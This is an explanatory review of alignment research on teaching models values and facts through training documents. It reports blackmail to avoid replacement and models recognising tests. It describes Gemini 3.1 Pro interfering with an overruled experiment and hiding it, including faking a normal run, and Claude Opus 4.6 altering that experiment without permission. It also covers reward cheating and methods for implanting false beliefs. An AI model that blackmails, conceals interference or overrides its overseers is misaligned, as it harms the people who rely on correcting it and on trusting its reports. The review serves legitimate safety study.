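Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The stories often narrated the AI character's thoughts to show it setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly. The researchers don't know whether this psychological content is necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI system would be enough.

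They think the stories help because a model reverts to behavior it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, which can lead to the self-fulfilling misalignment that Tice and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

A model might also memorise the constitution without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that recalled the constitution best also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. They take this as a sign that the models had at least partly internalised the content. The evidence is rather weak, because the models had read different amounts of text about the constitution, and reading more could improve recall and conduct separately. The researchers also found that models answered differently when asked what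 Claude thinks than when asked what they think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can know what Claude is supposed to believe without fully presenting those beliefs as its own.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, uses rewards and might undo the effects of earlier training. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and trained them all in environments that reward harmlessness. The three models kept their lead over the fourth.

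That is encouraging but limited, since these rewards pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### When later training points elsewhere

Other teams have used later training that was neutral or opposed to the documents, and their results are much less favourable.

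OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The models were then trained to reason, mostly with rewards for mathematics and code, and received no safety training. The model that had read about good behaviour still did better than the one that had read about bad behaviour on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the two did about equally well in more realistic conversations and tasks. The good-behaviour documents show AI systems making good choices but don't explain a spec, so the result is only indirect evidence about teaching principles. Even ordinary fine-tuning may erase some effects. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that the advantage from their value documents disappeared after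 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

Baines and colleagues tested principles more directly, using a fictional world in which an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading voyages. One group of models first trained on documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter, a list of rules about skills and fair turns that never mentions cost. Another group trained on documents describing dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit favour the same crew. When the researchers tested cases where the two disagree, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The experiment has the same design as the cheese experiment, but it produced a much clearer result, in a model of 110 billion parameters.

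The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time.

This was not simply forgetting, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives. Only the 164 replacements distinguished between them, so a sensible learner would pay attention to those. But it does mean that the documents acted only as a tie-breaker between the motives and didn't firmly commit the model to one. Real fine-tuning data contains mistakes too, like those Kumar and colleagues had to clean up.

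The documents gave more protection in the email scenarios. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with answers that violated the spec, and harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. When they replaced 20%, the rate returned to that of the original model.

#### Rules without demonstrations

Principles would be most useful if a model could apply them without having seen demonstrations. To test this, Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses and taught the other two only through the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

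They also made up a programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules. After reading about it, the largest model used the right rule in 75% of problems that tested four of them. Fine-tuning on exercises that covered only the other four lowered this to 50%, so practising some rules had weakened the model's use of those it had only read about.

#### Right answers about the charter

The charter model that had switched to pursuing profit still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed the charter, so asking it only about its principles would not have revealed the switch. In a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew.

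The interpretability team at Google DeepMind saw a similar gap when it adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits after midtraining but didn't reliably show them in conversation. With better data, midtraining improved results on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all of them. The model also interpreted some of the data in a way the team didn't intend. The team wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and every example in the data was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

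Baines and colleagues ran most of their conditions once, in artificial settings, and they expect the leading companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Their results cast doubt on whether documents alone can make up for gaps or errors in later training. They don't contradict the improvements at Anthropic, where documents, demonstrations and rewards all supported the same principles.

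### What a low score leaves open

Models trained on reasons behave much better in the blackmail scenarios, but this doesn't show that they understand the reasons. A model would also score well if it had learned the rule "always accept being replaced" or "never use private information against anyone". Evaluators could test whether a model has learned the first rule or respect for legitimate oversight by having the shutdown order come from a thief who has stolen the model. A model that had only learned to accept replacement would comply.

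The blackmail scenarios can also reveal few further differences, because Claude Opus 4.5 already scores 0% on them. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this score reflects their current tests and does not guarantee the same behaviour in other situations. Anthropic designed the original scenarios, trained the Claude models and reported the results. Li and colleagues worked with Anthropic through its fellowship programme. Baines and colleagues independently checked the Qwen figures, but they used the same test.

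New scenarios still bring out new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated AI company where an agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's representations of introspection, but the project lead overrules the agent and schedules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them, in one case by replacing the data with zeros and reporting a normal run. None of the Claude models hid anything, but Claude Opus 4.6, which belongs to the generation that Anthropic trained with its new methods, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models ordinarily behave. They do show that a model that almost never blackmails people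 can still override them in other ways.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind the cheese experiment, showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. This measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it considers unprompted.

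Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Literature Review*, a blog summary of Anthropic's original study, says that models resorted to blackmail far more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In the introspection scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, too few runs to show an effect in either direction.

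Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test, but they call this "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness". Kutasov and colleagues tested models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Those models could not remember the scenarios, but they might still have noticed that they were contrived.

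Teaching principles through documents might make this problem worse. The OpenAI researchers note that such training could reduce bad behaviour by making models better at recognising tests rather than by improving their values. A model trained on thousands of documents about AI systems facing shutdown may well treat an email about its own replacement as a likely test.

*A Calibrated Instrument* describes how researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The same adjustment in a model trained on spec documents could show whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

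## Teaching facts through documents and testing belief in them

A false fact is easier to test for than a value such as respect for human oversight. If researchers teach a model that cakes bake best at 450°F (about 230°C), they know exactly what they taught and that the model didn't learn it from ordinary recipes, which mostly give 350°F (about 175°C). They can look for the wrong temperature in everything the model does.

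The usual way to teach such a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that take the fact for granted and then train another model to predict their text. Developers who write documents about a model spec use much the same technique to teach values.

### From one false fact to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on 24 false facts. They started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that already worked as an assistant, and trained a separate copy of it for each fact. The procedure has four steps:

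1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and consequences, and settles points that the bare fact leaves open. If gravity followed a different law, for instance, a reader might ask whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It drafts ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact.
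3. The researchers put the same short marker in front of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the assistant on the mixture, adjusting a small set of added weights rather than the whole network.

The last step has the same objective as pretraining. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training lowers

loss = − Σ mₜ × log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The number mₜ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that the researchers mask. A masked token can still help the model predict what follows, but the model doesn't learn to produce it.

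Slocum and colleagues masked the loss on the marker, so the model learned to bring up the false fact mainly after the marker. Without the marker and the web pages, models brought up their new facts where they were not relevant. For example, a model trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they came from, starting with only paraphrases of the original description. Variety had little effect on direct questions about the fact, but models trained on varied documents did much better on tasks where the fact was only indirectly relevant. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result with invented biographies, where wording the same facts in several ways made them usable. A tester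 who asks only direct questions therefore can't tell a model that has connected the fact to other knowledge from one that has only learned to repeat it.

### Plausibility and the rival methods

Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four grades. Egregious facts, such as the cake temperature, contradict basic knowledge. Subtle facts are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other two grades concern recent events from before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ended. The training data includes the truth about the earlier events but nothing that contradicts a false report of the later ones.

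They compared training on the documents with two methods that take less compute, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) to make the false fact as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. Direct editing finds a layer where the network stores an association and changes the weights there, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. Editing can only handle short statements, so they broke each description into single-sentence edits.

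### Three tests of belief

A model that repeats "450°F" when asked about cakes may have learned only a phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure belief depth, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pretraining. They test whether the model uses the fact in distantly related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it in its activations the way it represents known truths.

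#### Using the fact elsewhere

In the cake example, the practical tasks included writing code for a smart oven and building a web page with a recipe. Other questions concerned consequences of the fact without mentioning it, such as heat safety rules in a commercial bakery. The questions least directly related to the fact required rough numerical estimates, such as the maintenance budget for bakery equipment, which depends on how fast ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

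Prompting and document training both did well here, although they were weaker on egregious facts in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one aspect of the fact without producing a coherent belief. Some effects of document training were surprisingly far-reaching. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

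But a model can also apply a fact because its instructions told it to, and the first test doesn't separate this from belief.

#### Holding on under challenge

In the second test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another version, they showed it a text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. In a third, another model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation and pointed out contradictions.

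Models often abandoned false beliefs given in a prompt but mostly kept those learned from documents. One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. They actually rejected it. When the researchers asked the document-trained model to find the error in a text about the vote, it disputed details of a six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment, with 59% against.

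Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues taught six of the facts to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, the model considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is the common advice, and still decided on 450°F. Models changed sides mid-reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning what they already believe. If so, future training could change this.

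The researchers also tested whether the models were only pretending to believe the false facts. An ordinary model told to pretend that a false fact was true did well on simple questions, but it did poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning, and it often stopped pretending when a wrong answer would cause real harm. Under the same conditions, models trained on the documents kept to subtle false facts and to false reports of earlier events. This is some of the best evidence that training on the documents does more than teach a model to play a role.

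The false law of gravity is a harder case. Newton's law gives the force between two masses as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them, and the documents replaced r² with r³. Doubling the distance would then cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. After training, the model used the cube when it solved physics problems. When the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it could correctly identify the law as false. A teacher who set only problems would conclude that this pupil had accepted the law, and one who set only critiques would conclude the opposite. The model may have kept both laws, with the form of the question deciding which one it uses.

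#### Looking at the activations

The third test uses linear probes. Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe on 200 true and false statements about everyday facts, such as whether a name belongs to a company or a plant. They applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted fact. For the cake, the probe would receive one statement with 450°F as the answer and one with 350°F. The implant counts as a success if the probe classifies the 450°F statement as true and the 350°F statement as false.

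Both prompting and document training passed this test for most facts but not for the most egregious ones. The test can't be very demanding, because prompted beliefs often gave way under challenge. The researchers built a stricter one by using documents to teach a single 8-billion-parameter model 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They fitted a probe to tell true from false across these topics and 20 others that the documents didn't cover, leaving out one topic each time and testing the probe on it. If even this probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, no simple weighted sum of the model's activations seems to separate it from real knowledge.

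The table summarises how document training fared on the second and third tests.

| Grade | Example | Under challenge | Ordinary probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Some beliefs give way | Fails for the most extreme facts | Detects the falsehoods |
| Subtle | Roman concrete absorbs methane | Mostly holds | Mostly reads as true | Detects the falsehoods |
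| Before the cutoff | A golfer turned down a rival league in 2022 | Mostly holds | Mostly reads as true | Misses 3 of 5 |
| After the cutoff | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Mostly holds | Mostly reads as true | Misses all |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model often found these false reports plausible too. The real events were surprising, and in the false versions they usually didn't happen.

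Detecting an implanted fact also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the stricter probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded. Slocum and colleagues exploited the same quirk by asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, and the model often named the implanted fact.

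This is good evidence that documents can produce something close to belief, provided the fact is plausible to the model. The more probability the model gave to the false answer before training, the more deeply it tended to believe the fact afterwards. However, the evidence for each grade comes from only five to nine facts, and the researchers developed their method on the Llama family, which they also used for most of the tests.

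### Teaching a model to believe its prompt

Document training needs a new run for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead tried to train one model that believes whatever fact appears in a special tag in its system prompt. Such a model would be useful for safety tests because evaluators could, for example, tell it that it isn't being tested and observe how it behaves.

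The method resembles that of Slocum and colleagues, except that each document follows a system prompt with its own fact in the tag. The researchers masked the prompt, so the model learned to continue from a given fact rather than to produce it. They trained the main model, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, on about 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. Some facts were true, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. In one question, the model had to estimate the elevation of Canada's capital.

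Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as belief only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. On causal questions and numerical estimates, the trained model did almost as well as a model trained on documents about only the fact being tested, except when the fact was about events after the model's cutoff. It did worse when users pushed back, and in practical tasks it more often said where the fact came from.

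They also looked for signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they make more likely. When the original model read a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up often. In the trained model, these words came up about as rarely for false facts as for true ones. The trained model could also still tell real places and things from invented ones, an ability that training on documents about a single fact had damaged.

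A second stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. This stage rewarded nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures, so a higher rate no longer showed deeper belief.

The practical benefit is also unproven. In early trials with agentic misalignment scenarios, putting a statement in the tag didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt. The researchers suggest that models this small often act as if they believed the ordinary prompt anyway.

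### Documents that warn against themselves

Slocum and colleagues wondered whether a more capable model would notice that its documents were fake and refuse to learn from them. To find out, they labelled the documents as synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. They also tried a longer label that identified the untrue parts. Both labels weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When the researchers asked models directly whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false.

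In May 2026, another team reported a larger experiment on this effect, which they call negation neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true. Then they added several sentences to the beginning and end of each document, warning that the story was made up and that nobody should believe it.

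In the main experiment, the team trained a separate copy of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on each claim. They measured belief with 50 questions per claim, some of which challenged the model to make sure it wasn't just repeating a phrase.

| What the model received | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
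| The documents with warnings in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. Repeating them before and after every sentence about the claim did not help much either. The team found the same effect in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model.

Two changes to the documents did reduce belief. When the warnings also described what really happened, for example by naming Noah Lyles as the winner of the race, average belief fell to 39.9%. The remaining belief was strongest for the most plausible claims. The team also wrote new documents that put the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief in the two claims they tested this way was 0% and 7%.

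The claim with the 7% rate was about an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was a dentist when asked open questions, but it sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. This happened because hundreds of sentences about a man who isn't a dentist still connect him with dentistry. When the team masked the words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

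Other labels were no better than warnings at preventing belief. The team tested four on the smaller Qwen model, including marking documents as fiction and giving a claim a 3% probability of being true. They tried each label in two formats, and belief rose from 12% to more than 97% in every case.

#### Examples of what not to do

The effect can extend from facts to behavior. The team wrote conversations in which an assistant behaves badly and began each with a warning that the model should not respond this way. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on these texts as documents, much as models are trained on web pages. Afterwards it misbehaved about as often as a model trained on bad conversations without a warning, especially in response to questions close to the training material. Not every model they tested did this.

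This matters for any lesson that teaches by bad example, such as the historical cases of corruption in Aydin and colleagues' honesty curriculum. The risk may be smaller for those cases, since third-person history differs from a transcript of an assistant misbehaving. But describing what an honest official did instead seems safer than just ending each case with a sentence of disapproval, because corrections worked much better than bare warnings.

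### Why the warning gets lost

The training objective doesn't require a model to believe the warning. If a document opens with a warning and then describes Sheeran's victory, a model can predict the description well whether it has learned "Sheeran won" or "Sheeran didn't win, but documents with this sort of warning describe him as the winner". Both fit the training documents, just as addition and quus both fit the same examples.

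The team tested this in two phases, using the smaller Qwen model and the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they trained the model on documents full of warnings, together with 150 questions about the claim. The original model supplied the answers, which either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The trained model learned to deny the claim, and it predicted unseen documents of the same kind just as well as a model trained without the questions. Both models had an average loss of 1.12, down from 2.00 at the start. So a model can fit the documents without believing them.

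In the second phase, the team removed the questions and kept training on the documents alone. The model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. The team conclude that training has an inductive bias, meaning it prefers some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Here, they conclude, the bias favours representing the claim as true. They call this explanation partial because it doesn't account for where the bias comes from.

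It helps explain why negation inside the sentence works. If the text reads "Sheeran did not win", the documents rule out the wrong solution, because a model that believes he won will predict the word "not" poorly and training will correct it.

A short follow-up supports this. The team put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, masked it, and trained the model to answer with one of the documents. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, probably because it could copy the claim from the message and didn't need to store it. Sutradhar and Roger's method appears to work similarly. With a low learning rate, their model believed a fact only when the fact was in the tag, but at higher rates it also believed the fact without the tag.

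The same reasoning offers another explanation for a result in *Believe It or Not*, where Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did prevent belief. They trained a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false account, labelled it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. They think the model learned the account only as part of a role-playing persona, so its ordinary beliefs did not change. But the prompt contained the whole account, so the model may not have needed to learn it. Training with the same instruction to pretend, but without the account in the prompt, would help distinguish the two explanations.

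### Questioning the model before the lesson

A model can interpret a document correctly when asked about it and still come to believe something false after training on it. Suppose a developer checks each lesson in a staged curriculum by showing the model the document and asking what it means. If the document is the Sheeran story with its warnings, the model will usually explain that the story is false. The developer then approves the lesson and trains on it, and the model ends up believing that Sheeran is an Olympic champion.

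Reading a text in the prompt and training on that text are different processes. When reading, the model can apply everything it knows about warnings, fiction and unreliable sources. Training adjusts the weights to make the text more predictable, and the model's opinion of the text need not affect the adjustment. For example, the original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. A model's ability to describe a document correctly therefore doesn't show what it will learn from training on it.

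A check after training is more informative, as long as the document isn't in the prompt and the questions go beyond its wording. Developers could also train a spare copy of the model on the lesson first and examine the copy. This wouldn't take much training for a single lesson, since implanted beliefs usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

These results also bear on the forum proposal to label stories about well-behaved AI systems as synthetic. The experiments with labelled documents suggest that a label would hardly weaken the stories' effect, but also that the model might believe the stories really happened, even though the developers had honestly told it otherwise.

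### Whether this undermines belief from documents

In the discussion of negation neglect on LessWrong, one commenter argued that synthetic document fine-tuning now seems to work for somewhat surprising reasons, which makes it less robust and less likely to work in future. The argument has some force. A person persuaded by 40,000 consistent documents, like those used to train the cake model, would stop believing them on learning that they were all fake, but for most of the facts the models did not. If the method depends on models ignoring signs that their training documents are fake, it could stop working once they learn to pay attention to those signs.

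The argument doesn't weaken the measurements. Whatever caused its belief, the cake model used the false temperature in new tasks and defended it in its reasoning. But negation neglect does rule out interpreting these results as a model believing a lesson because it found the lesson convincing. A teacher therefore can't treat deep belief as a sign that the model has judged the material to be sound.

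Slocum and colleagues have evidence that implanting facts may still work on future models. Larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, and training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the method made no difference. Another commenter had hoped that negation neglect would disappear in larger models and was surprised that GPT-4.1 still showed it.

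It is less clear whether the effect occurs in pretraining. Several commenters noted that language models correctly treat Harry Potter as fictional, though most of the novels' text carries no such label. One suggested that the variety of pretraining text explains this. A model that treated a false story as true everywhere would do badly on the many documents that contain the true one, so it has to learn which version fits each context. Fine-tuning on a single claim provides little of this pressure. Others suspected that the effect comes from the high learning rates of fine-tuning, or from training only a small set of added weights.

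One of the researchers replied that these ideas were worth testing and mentioned some evidence for the first. When half of the documents supported a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence, belief in the more outlandish claims ended up near zero. The researcher gave this figure from memory, and it isn't in the paper. The researchers also tried, on a small scale, to teach a model in advance what such warnings mean, with mixed or negative results.

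A model can also treat a story as fictional without being told that it is. One contributor trained Kimi K2.5 on documents, with no warnings, about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When the model was asked about major events in the city that year, its reasoning often mentioned the earthquake and then dismissed it as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The contributor later thought the learning rate had been too low, so the belief may just have been weak.

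Retracted papers might be a way to test whether negation neglect occurs outside the laboratory, because journals often leave a retracted paper's text unchanged and add a notice at the top. In rough early trials, the team found cases in which a model gave a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper. They didn't treat this as proof, since the model may also have been trained on copies from before the retraction.

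## Finding out what a model has read into its training examples

Researchers who teach a model a false baking temperature know what to test for afterwards. Testing is harder when the model learns something from its examples that nobody meant to teach.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 only on exchanges in which a user asks the assistant to name a bird species and it gives a nineteenth-century name no longer in use, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. In one answer about gender roles, it called itself an AI developed in the nineteenth century. In another, it wrote that a woman's proper work was in the household.

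Other versions of the experiment had similar results. A model trained to name Israeli dishes when asked for any food brought up Israel far more than usual. Another, trained on former names of German cities, began to speak as a German citizen, usually one living between the 1910s and the 1940s.

The bird examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would", just as sums of small numbers fit both addition and quus. Reading the examples one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each is a harmless name that people once used.

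### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of this kind is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models also became more likely to express views hostile to humans in conversations unrelated to code.

Training examples don't have to be harmful to produce misaligned answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature and answers that showed very unusual tastes. In these examples, the assistant might say that the music it likes is "Out-of-tune recorder solos". This model gave misaligned answers to other questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model perceives ill will in such answers, where a person would probably see only eccentricity.

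The effect also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in models with more than 200 billion parameters but not in those with fewer than 70 billion, although Tan and colleagues did produce it in a model with 32 billion. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed several times over pretraining.

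### How a narrow lesson spreads

A post on LessWrong offers an explanation based on pretraining. To predict text by millions of writers, a network has to infer what sort of person wrote each passage. Some of its internal machinery will therefore represent facts such as "the author is Israeli" and influence many predictions. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, including the machinery that represents the kind of author who would give them. That machinery then also affects answers on other subjects.

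A simplified calculation shows how strong this push could be. Suppose the model treats each text t as the work of one of several kinds of author a, so that

p(t) = Σ p(a) × p(t | a)

Here p(a) is the weight the model gives to each kind of author before it sees the text, and p(t | a) is the probability that such an author would write it. Suppose also that the weights come from adjustable scores through the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. A training step on t then changes the score of each kind of author in proportion to

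p(a | t) − p(a)

This is how much more probable that author looks after the text than before it.

Suppose the model gives nineteenth-century authors a weight of 1%, and they are a thousand times more likely than modern ones to write "Brown Titlark". That answer raises their probability to about 91%, so the training step increases their score by 0.90 units. If the same scores influence answers about gender roles, those answers will change too.

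This is only an illustration, since real networks probably don't keep a list of authors. Training could also teach the narrow lesson about birds, by making "Brown Titlark" more probable for a modern assistant. Both changes help the model predict the examples, and we can't tell from the calculation how much of each will happen.

### Inoculation prompting

If a model generalises according to who seems to have written its training examples, developers may be able to change how it generalises by giving it another explanation for the examples. Inoculation prompting does this with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. Developers add the prompt to the training examples and remove it when they use the model.

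Tan and colleagues first tried this on a harmless case. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on them. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but no longer in all capitals.

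They also trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. It later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also works against emergent misalignment. The researchers tested it on three datasets: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the unusual tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The result for the unusual tastes is surprising, because liking recorder solos isn't evil, but it fits the idea that the model had read malice into those examples.

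They compared four prompts on the insecure code to find out whether the content of the prompt mattered.

| System prompt during training | Prevented emergent misalignment |
|---|---|
| Calls the assistant malicious and evil | Yes |
| Says that its code often contains a subtle error | Yes |
| Similar wording, but with no mention of errors | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No |

The third prompt is a good control because it shows that the effect doesn't come simply from training with an extra instruction that is later removed.

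In the simplified calculation, a prompt that describes the author in advance leaves little for training to change. If the system prompt said "You are a naturalist writing in 1850", the model might give nineteenth-century authors a probability of 99% before it reached the bird's name. The name could then raise that probability by at most one percentage point, instead of 90. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

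Another of their experiments supports this. They taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using "You are Bob" as the system prompt during this second training kept the model from picking up Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, so the prompt worked through an association the model had only just learned. "You are Alice" was much less effective against capitals, which the explanation doesn't account for.

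Anthropic has applied the method to reinforcement learning. It trained a model on tasks with flaws that let it collect rewards by cheating, and once the model cheated regularly, it also misbehaved more on other tests. A prompt telling it not to cheat made this general misbehaviour nearly 50% worse than no prompt. The two prompts that most strongly encouraged cheating reduced the misbehaviour by about 70% or more. A likely reason is that the rewards strengthen disobedience when the model cheats against instructions, but strengthen cooperation when the prompt invites it to cheat.

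Inoculation seems to work where labels calling a document false did not, perhaps because the prompt gets even the untrained model to produce similar text, whereas a label only comments on the text. But inoculated models still give misaligned answers in rare cases, and some ordinary system prompts about coding bring the bad behaviour back. Small differences in wording also matter. Prompts that mention "malice" worked better than prompts that only mention being "evil".

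The developer also has to guess the unwanted reading before writing the prompt. The method could help test such guesses. If the prompt about the nineteenth century was the only one that stopped the bird model from changing its views on women, that would be fairly good evidence about how the model had read the bird names. A prompt's failure would be weaker evidence, because the method is sensitive to wording.

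### Screening examples before training

Ideally, developers would know how a model will read an example before training on it, and the LessWrong post suggests using interpretability tools to find out. Its author is concerned with examples that look virtuous but don't sound sincere. In one experiment, a character-trained version of GPT-4.1 described a request for help with cheating on a test as "a moment of extreme moral gravity". A reviewer who only checks that the assistant declines would approve of this response. But the base model may read it as written by someone making a show of virtue, and training on it could then teach the model to do the same.

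The proposed screening has four steps:

1. Developers train a sparse autoencoder on the base model. This is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as deception or role-play.
2. They run every candidate example through the base model and record which features become active.
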